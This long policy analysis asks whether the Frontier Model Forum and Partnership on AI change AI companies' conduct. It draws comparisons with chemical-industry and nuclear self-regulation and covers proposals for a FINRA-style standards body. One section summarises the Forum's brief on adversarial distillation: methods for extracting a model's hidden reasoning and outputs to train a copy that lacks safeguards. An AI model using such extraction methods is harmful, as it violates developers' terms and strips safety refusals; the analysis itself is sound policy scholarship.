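METR is at least as plausible a source of the shared practices as the Forum. It now gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the Code, and it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. The same practice could therefore have reached both the companies and the regulator through METR, without the Forum's involvement.

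The Partnership's influence on the Code is harder still to isolate. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code after consulting more than 1,000 participants, so any one charity's advice competed with that of many others. Some of the Partnership's 2023 recommendations have since appeared in law. For example, it asked developers to notify regulators of critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Future of Life Institute. But legislators could have taken the old idea of notifying an authority after an accident from aviation, medicine or cybersecurity, so the resemblance is too general to show that the Partnership influenced the law.

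Governments can also influence companies. The Code treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and Google DeepMind added the subject when it revised its framework soon afterwards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* takes this as evidence that the Code is affecting what companies disclose. However, one of the Index's researchers, Rishi Bommasani, helped to write the Code, and Google may have had its own reasons for the change. The timing still suggests that the Code had some influence, and manipulation was not among the risks on which the Forum had found a consensus. The same revision left out a term that the Forum had proposed.

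### Law, public pressure and the White House

Companies were responding to several pressures, most of which affected members and non-members alike. The EU's Code appeared in mid-2025, and regulators could impose penalties under the AI Act from August 2026. California and New York passed their laws in the second half of 2025. The Future of Life Institute connects these deadlines with the fuller frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI then published. xAI was not a member in 2025 but improved its framework at about the same time as the members.

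Forum members also responded differently to the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in full, but Meta refused. Mistral signed but still finished last in the July 2026 index. Signing a code of practice, like signing a pledge, is therefore a poor measure of adoption.

Public pressure grew during the same period. Families sued OpenAI and other companies over suicides that they blamed on chatbots, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5 led to front-page coverage of the strength of one company's safeguards. A company that strengthened its testing in the summer of 2026 therefore had ample reason to do so even if it had not read an issue brief.

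The White House commitments of 2023 helped to bring the Forum about. In the text that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the signatories promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum that same month. The founders therefore joined partly because the government asked them to, and the conduct that earned them high scores may also be partly a result of that request. If so, the commitments could explain both the Forum and the high scores, even if neither caused the other.

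The newest competing cause is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary plan from September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) On 3 December the White House said that the six signatories had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. It also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls. The Accord cannot have affected any of the scores above, since they rely on evidence from June or earlier. It will make the next round of scores much harder to interpret, because outside audits were the area where the members had made the least progress and the Forum's advice was weakest.

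The Accord's signatories differ from the Forum's members, which offers one way to separate the two influences. Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but are not in the Forum, while Amazon and Microsoft are in the Forum but did not sign. If Nvidia and xAI hire independent auditors in early 2027 and Amazon and Microsoft do not, the Accord will be the more likely cause. If Amazon and Microsoft hire auditors just as quickly, the Forum is more likely to have influenced them, although they might also be keeping up with competitors or preparing for a law that would apply to everyone.

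## Whether membership protects reputations without changing conduct

Outsiders can easily check whether a company belongs to the Forum or the Partnership, but few can check how long it tested its latest model or what it did about a bad result. People who have no better evidence may therefore treat membership as a sign of responsibility. Wang and colleagues did so when they counted Forum membership towards a company's score on the White House commitments. If every member gets the same credit, a company that changes very little can benefit from the reputation of more careful members.

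### Why a weak performer would join

Suppose three of a body's ten members pay for thorough outside testing and seven don't. A legislator who sees only the membership list might guess that each member has a 30% chance of being careful. The seven careless companies gain, because they would look worse if the legislator could see their conduct. The three careful ones lose unless they can prove their conduct another way. If they leave, the legislator can learn even less from the list.

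King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this effect a "smoke screen". A common standard makes firms look alike, so critics find it harder to single out the worst. After an accident, a member can also argue that it followed accepted industry practice and was not negligent. Both benefits matter most to firms with something to hide, so a body that cannot punish or exclude anyone tends to attract weak performers, a problem economists call adverse selection. A related problem, moral hazard, arises when a firm joins in good faith but makes less effort once outside pressure eases.

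Careful firms may still have reason to stay. A large, well-known company suffers when any firm disgraces its industry, so it may benefit from raising the general standard even if others contribute nothing. King and Lenox also describe how a body can change conduct without fines. Executives can embarrass a lagging firm at a private meeting, staff can pick up new norms from their counterparts, and firms can copy methods that save them money.

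Small groups need sanctions less than large ones, because one or two members may care enough to bear most of the burden. The Forum should therefore need them less than the much larger Partnership. The Forum's entry criteria should also keep out the weakest developers, so the more likely problem is a member that lowers its standards after joining. Consistent with this, the Forum's members mostly scored better than non-members in outside assessments of AI companies, but several later weakened their promises to pause.

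### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry offers an unusually good test of the theory because large plants must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) whether or not their owners belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore compare members' emissions with non-members'.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association set up Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even companies with clean records had reputations to repair.

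Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required a company to have a programme for reducing waste but did not require a specific reduction. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Forum similarly advises companies to set thresholds in their frameworks but lets them choose where.

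King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. In 1990, when 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care, the members were disproportionately large and well known, and they were dirtier than comparable firms.

This fits the theory of adverse selection, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Companies already in the association had to adopt Responsible Care, so many of the 130 presumably hadn't joined to hide behind it. King and Lenox also found little difference between existing members and the firms that joined over the next six years.

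King and Lenox found that members' emissions, relative to those of similar plants, improved more slowly than non-members'. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between firms, largely because few firms joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50%, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement even though non-members were improving at least as fast.

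Non-members began reducing pollution faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their old pace. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme turned critics' attention towards firms outside it. If so, membership protected firms' reputations, while non-members did more to reduce pollution.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Firms whose pollution was unusually hard to reduce might have joined to get help, which would make a useful programme look ineffective. To rule this out, the researchers looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, political pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might push the whole company towards joining without directly changing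 anything at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme, and its pollution intensity by an estimated 15.1%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the 15.9% increase would cancel more than three years of reductions.

The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because the method assumes that a company which learns to clean up one plant does not use that knowledge at its others, which may not always be true. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft covering 2,735 plants, found that pollution intensity rose by 7–9% in some versions of the analysis and showed no clear change in others. But neither the draft nor the published study found that the programme made the average member's plant cleaner.

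Accidents seem to be different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members' safety performance improved. One likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same economists put US losses from chemical accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A voluntary programme may work reasonably well when its advice also saves its members money.

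An AI company has its own reasons to prevent theft of its models or copying by rivals, and the best-confirmed use of the Forum's confidential channel is to counter copying. Delaying a profitable release to protect people outside the company is closer to the pollution case.

### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the programme was losing its value even as a signal. Government rules covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so members were getting credit mostly for what the law already required. The Forum's entry criteria could lose their value as a signal in the same way now that California requires large developers to publish a framework.

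The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced a reform that year. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to Lenox's research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that the UN's Johannesburg summit had formally recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. The programme could evidently win official praise even though King and Lenox had published good evidence two years earlier that it had not reduced members' pollution.

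From 2005, independent auditors had to certify each member, and every company had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme improve. King thinks successful programmes need impartial checks as well as a threat from regulators or campaigners.

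*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) tested whether the audits reduced pollution. Using data from 1995 to 2010, the study compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. In these preliminary results, members' emissions fell slightly more than they otherwise would have, but the difference could have been due to chance. Members' plants polluted more than the others before and after the reform.

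The likely explanation is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals and could demonstrate progress, but did not hold it to a fixed level of emissions. Vidovic and colleagues also note that the association had never expelled a member for non-compliance.

An AI company could hire an auditor on similar terms. The auditor might confirm that the company has a framework, a safety committee and a schedule of tests, without asking whether the tests were any good or whether a bad result delayed a release. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have promised the White House outside auditors, who will be much more useful if they can examine results and decisions as well as procedures.

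### Why peer inspection worked in nuclear power

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) is the standard account of how INPO changed the industry. The title comes from a remark by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Another serious accident at any plant could have led the public to demand the closure of them all, so each company had a direct interest in the safety of the others.

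INPO acted on that interest by inspecting its members. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes these inspections as part of its study of INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. A team of about 20 people examined each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and most of the rest were on loan from other nuclear companies. They spent two weeks at the site and several more preparing and reviewing their findings, so a manager could not satisfy them with a well-written policy.

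INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them every grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Rees quotes one chief executive who called this "management by embarrassment" and said that none of them wanted to look like a poor performer in front of their peers.

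Companies also faced financial pressure. The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums for the best sites. A company that left INPO would probably have risked losing its insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backed INPO with its power to close a plant. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the two worked together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, resisted for years despite repeated inspections and stern letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several of Philadelphia Electric's top managers lost their jobs in 1988.

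INPO's history also complicates the case for publishing everything. At first, INPO sent each inspection report to the whole industry. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) recounts that Rees read dozens of these reports and found them so tactful that they were evasive, because chief executives worried about who might see them. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and its head said that discussions became more candid. Secrecy did little harm because inspectors had seen the plant, rival chief executives saw its grade, and INPO told the regulator about serious problems.

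The average US nuclear plant ran at under 50% of its capacity in the early 1970s and at almost 91% in 2010, and automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But Taylor and Wolak also attribute these improvements to company mergers, new financial incentives and changes at the NRC. Every nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemical companies. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution.

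INPO has also missed serious problems. Lochbaum (2008) points to the near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and to shutdowns of more than a year at both that plant and the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan. INPO's standards are higher than the regulator's, so a plant that breaks federal rules must already have fallen below INPO's standards without INPO correcting it.

### How the two AI bodies compare

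| Feature | INPO | The Forum | The Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of members | About 20 people visit each site every two years | None announced | Reviews what developers disclose, without inspecting them |
| Ratings | Chief executives see a grade for every site | None announced | Publishes ratings for groups of developers |
| Financial penalty for poor conduct | Higher insurance premiums | None announced | None announced |
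| Regulator behind it | The NRC, which can close a plant | None that enforces its advice | None that enforces its advice |
| Board | Mostly chief executives | Mostly policy executives from member firms | Equal numbers from companies and non-profits |
| Yearly budget | $99 million (2010) | $3 million in revenue (2025) | $8.4 million in spending (2024) |

The Forum looks more like Responsible Care before its reform than like INPO. The main difference from INPO is that INPO's staff went to see what members were doing and could take a bad result to someone with power over the company. The Forum's all-industry board matters less, because INPO had one too. INPO's founders considered outside directors but decided against them on the argument that the industry would not accept their authority.

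The Forum could copy part of this with fairly little effort. Specialists from five member firms could test the sixth firm's safeguards each year, and the Forum could show the results to all six chief executives in private. The members already have a confidential channel and people who know how to break a model's safeguards. Their lawyers would have to check the plan against antitrust law, and someone would have to stop the testers from learning commercial secrets. Neither problem looks harder than those the firms solved for their information-sharing agreement.

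The conditions that made utilities accept INPO would be harder to reproduce. Regulators limited competition between utilities, so a company could help a neighbour without losing customers to it. AI developers compete for the same customers. It is also less clear that one developer's failure would hurt the others. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had to withdraw its models while its rivals could keep selling theirs. A much worse incident might bring restrictions on everyone, but the AI industry has not yet had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island.

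That episode did show that a government can take a frontier model off the market within hours. Rees called the NRC the nuclear industry's "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and AI companies now have some reason to fear a similar threat from government. But no official yet relies on the Forum to report which members are falling short.

### Access Now's resignation

The best-known complaint from inside either body came from Access Now, a group that defends human rights in digital technology and joined the Partnership in about 2019. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it wanted to help create and enforce ways of holding companies accountable, and that ethical principles could be only a first step.

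Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020. Its letter complained that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Access Now had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technology for mass surveillance, and accepted that the Partnership would never adopt that position.

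In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that it had been running programmes for only two years and that changing an industry takes longer. She thought it had already influenced some "incremental choices" by companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where taking a position would do the most good, and that it could also help by informing the debate.

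Lyons gave little evidence that membership had changed companies' conduct. In the example where she named companies, Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest overseen by the Partnership. Joining a contest is useful, but it does not require a company to change a product. Lyons also mentioned effects on how companies handled fairness and transparency, but she would not name the companies, so outsiders could not check her claim.

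On facial recognition, by comparison, some companies did change course that year. In June 2020, during the largest protests in US history, Amazon and Microsoft, both partners, announced that they would temporarily stop selling the technology to police. The Partnership had taken no position on whether anyone should use it. Several partners, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International, had campaigned for bans, but they did not need the Partnership to do that.

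Access Now's letter gives one participant's judgement after a single year, and Access Now would probably have left anyway because of its disagreement over bans. The Partnership has since done more to examine companies, especially in its transparency reports. But the complaint that companies felt little obligation to respond was still partly justified five years later, when OpenAI, a partner, did not answer the Partnership's request to check facts about itself.

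No former employee or participant of the Forum appears to have given a comparable public account. This is little evidence of how well the Forum works, because it has no civil-society members who could resign in protest. The people who know most about it work for the member firms and have obvious reasons not to criticise it publicly.

### How critics received the Forum's launch

The founders announced the Forum five days after making their first voluntary commitments at the White House. In *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*, Zakrzewski and Tiku grouped it with earlier Silicon Valley bodies, including Meta's Oversight Board. Consumer advocates had criticised such bodies for diverting policymakers from legislation. The day before the launch, Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that the companies behind AI were the same ones that had escaped regulation over social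 media.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that regulation "needs to come externally", according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*. She also thought that talk of machines taking over drew attention away from data theft, surveillance and insecure work. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, welcomed the discussion between companies but called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules.

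Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, was less worried. He said in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...* (Confino, 2023) that companies would always know more about their systems than regulators do, so lawmakers should use the Forum's expertise with caution. He held policymakers responsible for preventing undue influence, because nobody should expect a company's representatives to be altruists.

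These were predictions made before the Forum had done anything, so they are not evidence of reputational cover, but they did identify the right things to watch. Harrison Dupré's point about enforcement has held up, since the Forum still has no announced way to penalise a member. The founders' launch statement, published by Anthropic (2023), promised an advisory board to help guide the Forum's strategy. That might have brought in some independent judgement, but the directors the Forum listed two years later all worked for member firms.

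The fear that voluntary schemes displace law has a precedent. As *Changing Business as Usual* recounts, US electric utilities opposed rules on toxic coal ash and followed a voluntary plan instead, and the EPA held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The AI record is less clear. The European Union, California and New York all adopted binding rules after the Forum began, so it did not stop regulation in general. The main US federal measures remained voluntary, but there is no good evidence that Congress would have acted sooner without the Forum.

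### Membership as a public promise

Defenders of voluntary bodies can reply that a public promise gives critics something to use against a company. A firm that joins the Forum has to acknowledge severe risks and publish its own safety guidelines. If it later skips a test, a journalist can compare its conduct with what it promised, and an employee who wants more time for testing can cite advice that the company helped to write.

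Peach Bottom is a strong case of members holding another member to a shared standard, but INPO could rely on inspectors' findings and on a regulator that had already closed the plant. No equally clear case has come to light of critics or employees using an AI company's membership of the Forum or the Partnership to force it to change a decision about a model. Staff may have won such arguments in private.

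The retreat from promises to pause shows how easily a company can escape an expectation it set for itself. Critics pointed to the companies' earlier promises, which made the retreat more embarrassing. But the companies did not restore the promises, and the Forum announced no consequences for the members concerned.

Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 is a better sign that members do not simply protect one another, but Amazon does not seem to have accused Anthropic of breaking any Forum standards.

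A public promise has more force when it is specific and outsiders can see whether a company has kept it. The Partnership required case studies on synthetic media, and anyone who looked at its website could have seen if one was missing. A company that promises to consider independent testing "where appropriate" can decide every year that testing isn't appropriate and still list its membership.

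## Whether the bodies mainly serve their largest members

Some critics accept that the Forum and the Partnership influence companies, but think their largest members benefit most. A body could favour large members by deciding who may join, by writing rules that large firms already meet, or by speaking to government for an industry it only partly represents. Any of these could create a barrier to entry, a cost that newcomers must bear and that established firms have already paid or can easily afford.

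### Who gets in

Lack of technical ability no longer explains every absence from the Forum. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot would very probably pass the Forum's capability test, since a firm only has to beat models that have been in wide use for at least a year.

The requirement to publish safety guidelines probably keeps out more companies. Mistral and Z.ai still had no frontier AI framework in July 2026. But writing one costs far less than training a frontier model, and several non-members, including Cohere and G42, have published one. The requirement also has an obvious safety purpose.

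There is no public record of the Forum turning anyone away, and Chinese developers may never have applied. They would be awkward members anyway, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Forum's confidential channel to detect copying by Chinese companies. The absences could therefore reflect either exclusion or outsiders' lack of interest.

Outsiders do lose something, whatever the reason. They can read the Forum's texts, but they don't receive its warnings about jailbreaks and attackers.

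The Partnership has no capability test for membership and has a far wider membership than the Forum, but few smaller developers have joined. None of the smaller companies in its 2026 transparency report, such as Cohere, Mistral and Stability AI, was a partner. Charities and universities can counter the large companies on subjects such as workers' pay, but they have little reason to notice that a recommendation would be expensive for a smaller developer such as Cohere.

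### Whose practice becomes the rule

The Forum bases its advice mostly on what its members already do, so they usually have little to change. Some of it would be expensive for non-members, and a cost that is minor for a very large company can take up much of a small developer's budget.

However, the Forum's advice is not binding, and many small companies would never need the expensive tests. The Forum accepts a simple comparison with an older, safe model when the new one is consistently weaker. Small companies can also use the Forum's list of framework components and its descriptions of evaluation methods for free, which should save them some work. How many have done so is unknown. The advice would burden small companies if a government or a large customer made it compulsory for everyone. California's law avoids this by applying its framework requirement only to large frontier developers.

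Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. The two biological safeguards found in all six members' frameworks, refusal training and monitoring, are much less effective once a model is on other people's computers, so they suit companies that keep models on their own servers. The Forum has acknowledged that downloadable models need different measures, but no title in its publications list to July 2026 is about them. The Partnership went further and advised developers to restrict access to frontier models at first.

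This puts open developers at a disadvantage, but the risks do differ, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. The largest companies also disagree about open-weight models. Meta released them while it was a Forum member. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote a letter supporting them, which most of the biggest AI companies signed but Anthropic did not (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). The Forum's near-silence looks more like the result of disagreement among its members than a plan to protect closed models.

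### The brief on copying models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Alpaca, from researchers at Stanford, was one of the first examples, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 issue brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, distinguishes adversarial distillation from authorised distillation, which happens inside a company or under a permissive open-source licence. Adversarial distillation often relies on covert access and breaks the terms of use set by the teacher model's developer.

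The Forum described five methods of copying a model. Three target the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before an answer, which companies usually hide. A copier can get the model to reveal its reasoning on difficult science problems, improve someone else's reasoning, or grade an answer and explain the grade. In the fourth method, the copier collects the model's answers to a large set of chosen prompts. In the fifth, the copier trains a separate system to distinguish the original model's answers from the copy's, then trains the copy until that system can no longer tell them apart.

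The safety argument is that a student model can acquire a teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. A student trained on thousands of successful programming sessions may learn to find software flaws, but those sessions contain few refusals for it to copy. The concern is reasonable, particularly for hacking and weapons.

The Forum distinguishes adversarial distillation from other distillation more by permission than by danger. A start-up that copies a model against its developer's terms could be carrying out adversarial distillation even if it then adds strong safeguards, whereas a company that distils an open model under a permissive licence is not, even if it adds none. The Forum repeatedly calls the copiers "malicious actors", although many of them presumably want a cheap product rather than a weapon. It lists general reasoning as one of the four kinds of ability they target, and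 this is a large part of what customers pay for.

Security and commercial interests coincide on distillation, although the Forum did not mention lost revenue. Its largest members would want to stop unauthorised copying of their models even if every copy were harmless, while a smaller developer may see distillation as the cheapest way to catch up.

The Forum was otherwise fairly restrained. It noted that every method it described also has benign uses, warned against impeding legitimate research, and proposed no law or penalty. Washington went further in April, when the White House issued a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. LawAI describes both measures in a legal commentary and questions the common assumption that distillation is theft. Nothing public shows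 that the Forum's brief led to either measure. Still, of the Forum's publications, this brief is the best evidence that the Forum serves its largest members, because if safety were its only purpose, it would have distinguished dangerous copies from harmless ones.

### Who speaks to government

The Forum represents its members jointly in Washington through comments to agencies and testimony such as Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*. Smaller developers have no say in what it tells officials. To show that this harms them, critics would need to identify a policy that the Forum requested, the government adopted and smaller rivals opposed, but the public record contains no such case.

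The largest companies also have more direct ways to reach the government. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the White House Accord of September 2026 himself. According to an unnamed source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026).

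The leaders of three member firms publicly disagree on the biggest question, what kind of regulator AI should have. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares their proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that, like the aviation regulator, could block a release from the first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision. The Forum can hardly speak for the industry when its leaders disagree this much.

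### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis's version became the basis for the plan that followed. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up a standards body, paid for mostly by industry, whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would work in four steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as frontier-class.
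2. The developer voluntarily submits the model for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other fields, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of release in the US market.

The body Demis Hassabis proposed would first develop tests with the leading companies and later write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies. Its rules would apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed, but would exempt start-ups and universities with weaker models. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

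The proposal was popular at first. Kahn reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar and usually an opponent of tech regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests mandatory.

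### What FINRA can do

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and can enforce rules for its members. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by members' fees, that also licenses securities professionals and monitors markets for manipulation.

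FINRA has power because US law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to it. A firm can't escape the rules by resigning, and one that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can review its penalties. The law also forbids FINRA to burden competition more than its purposes require.

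| | The Forum | The planned authority, as reported | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Frontier developers that choose to join | Undecided | Almost all brokerage firms that deal with the public |
| Main work | Advice, confidential warnings, research grants | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Binding rules, inspections and licences |
| Penalties | None announced | None announced | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
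| Federal supervisor | None | None | The SEC |

Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, thought its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to follow the rules. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted". Kahn also cites the consultancy SLCG, which identified at least 13 firms that deserved the label, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year. An AI body with voluntary members and no supervisor would find it even harder to act against the companies that fund it.

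### How the federal version stalled

Most of what is known about the federal plan comes from unnamed sources. According to Kahn, Bloomberg's sources said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI body under the SEC and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that by September the White House was considering two models, both run by industry.

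Reports differ on how strongly Zuckerberg objected to Trump's AI regulator plan. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) repeats a Business Insider story sourced to a senior White House official. According to that story, Trump telephoned Zuckerberg in August, and Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan but wanted appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

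The Wall Street Journal then reported that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk had each met Trump and raised concerns. According to 정's (2026) account of the story in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, their main worry was that the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If this is right, Musk had changed his mind since July. The administration was split too. Wiles and Bessent favoured more oversight, while Sacks argued for as little regulation as possible. A draft executive order did not win enough support, and the plan stalled.

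None of the three objectors runs a small company, and they were not speaking for start-ups. Meta would have faced standards shaped by its closest rivals. Nvidia sells chips to almost every company competing in AI, so a slowdown would probably hurt its sales. The objectors' argument about concentration may still be correct.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies went ahead without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* first reported their talks, again citing unnamed sources. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed on the record that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

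Unnamed sources told The Information that the companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the qualifications of outside auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. The standards would be voluntary, according to *谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

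李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives a fuller account of the same report. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave testing to others, such as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had discussed former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice among the candidates for senior posts, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

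By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the authority had launched, and the September reports remained the main source of information about it. The companies may have continued the plan in private, or the White House Accord, with its own deadlines for outside auditors, may have made it less urgent.

### What the plan implies about the Forum

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Forum with Microsoft. Their wish for another body suggests they think the Forum can't do this work in its present form. The Forum has published advice on testing, third-party assessment and incident reporting, which are close to the new authority's three reported functions. But it does not certify auditors or check whether members follow its advice.

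The Forum's membership may also be part of the reason, since Meta had a seat on its board in 2025 and a plan that Zuckerberg reportedly opposed would have been difficult to pursue there. Three companies that broadly agree can move faster than a divided group of six, but the rest of the industry will give their standards less weight.

李 relays a less flattering explanation from an unnamed person who had worked with the Forum. In this person's view, companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation without solving the underlying problem. The authority's founders could address this criticism by giving it a power that the Forum lacks, such as publishing the name of a company that refuses an audit.

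### Better practice or higher barriers

A stronger body could spread good practice in ways the Forum has not managed. It could define what counts as "significant" help to an attacker, run the same test on every company's model, and publish results that a company would rather keep quiet. Smaller developers might also gain, because a start-up could prove its safety to customers such as banks with one recognised certificate instead of answering a different questionnaire from each.

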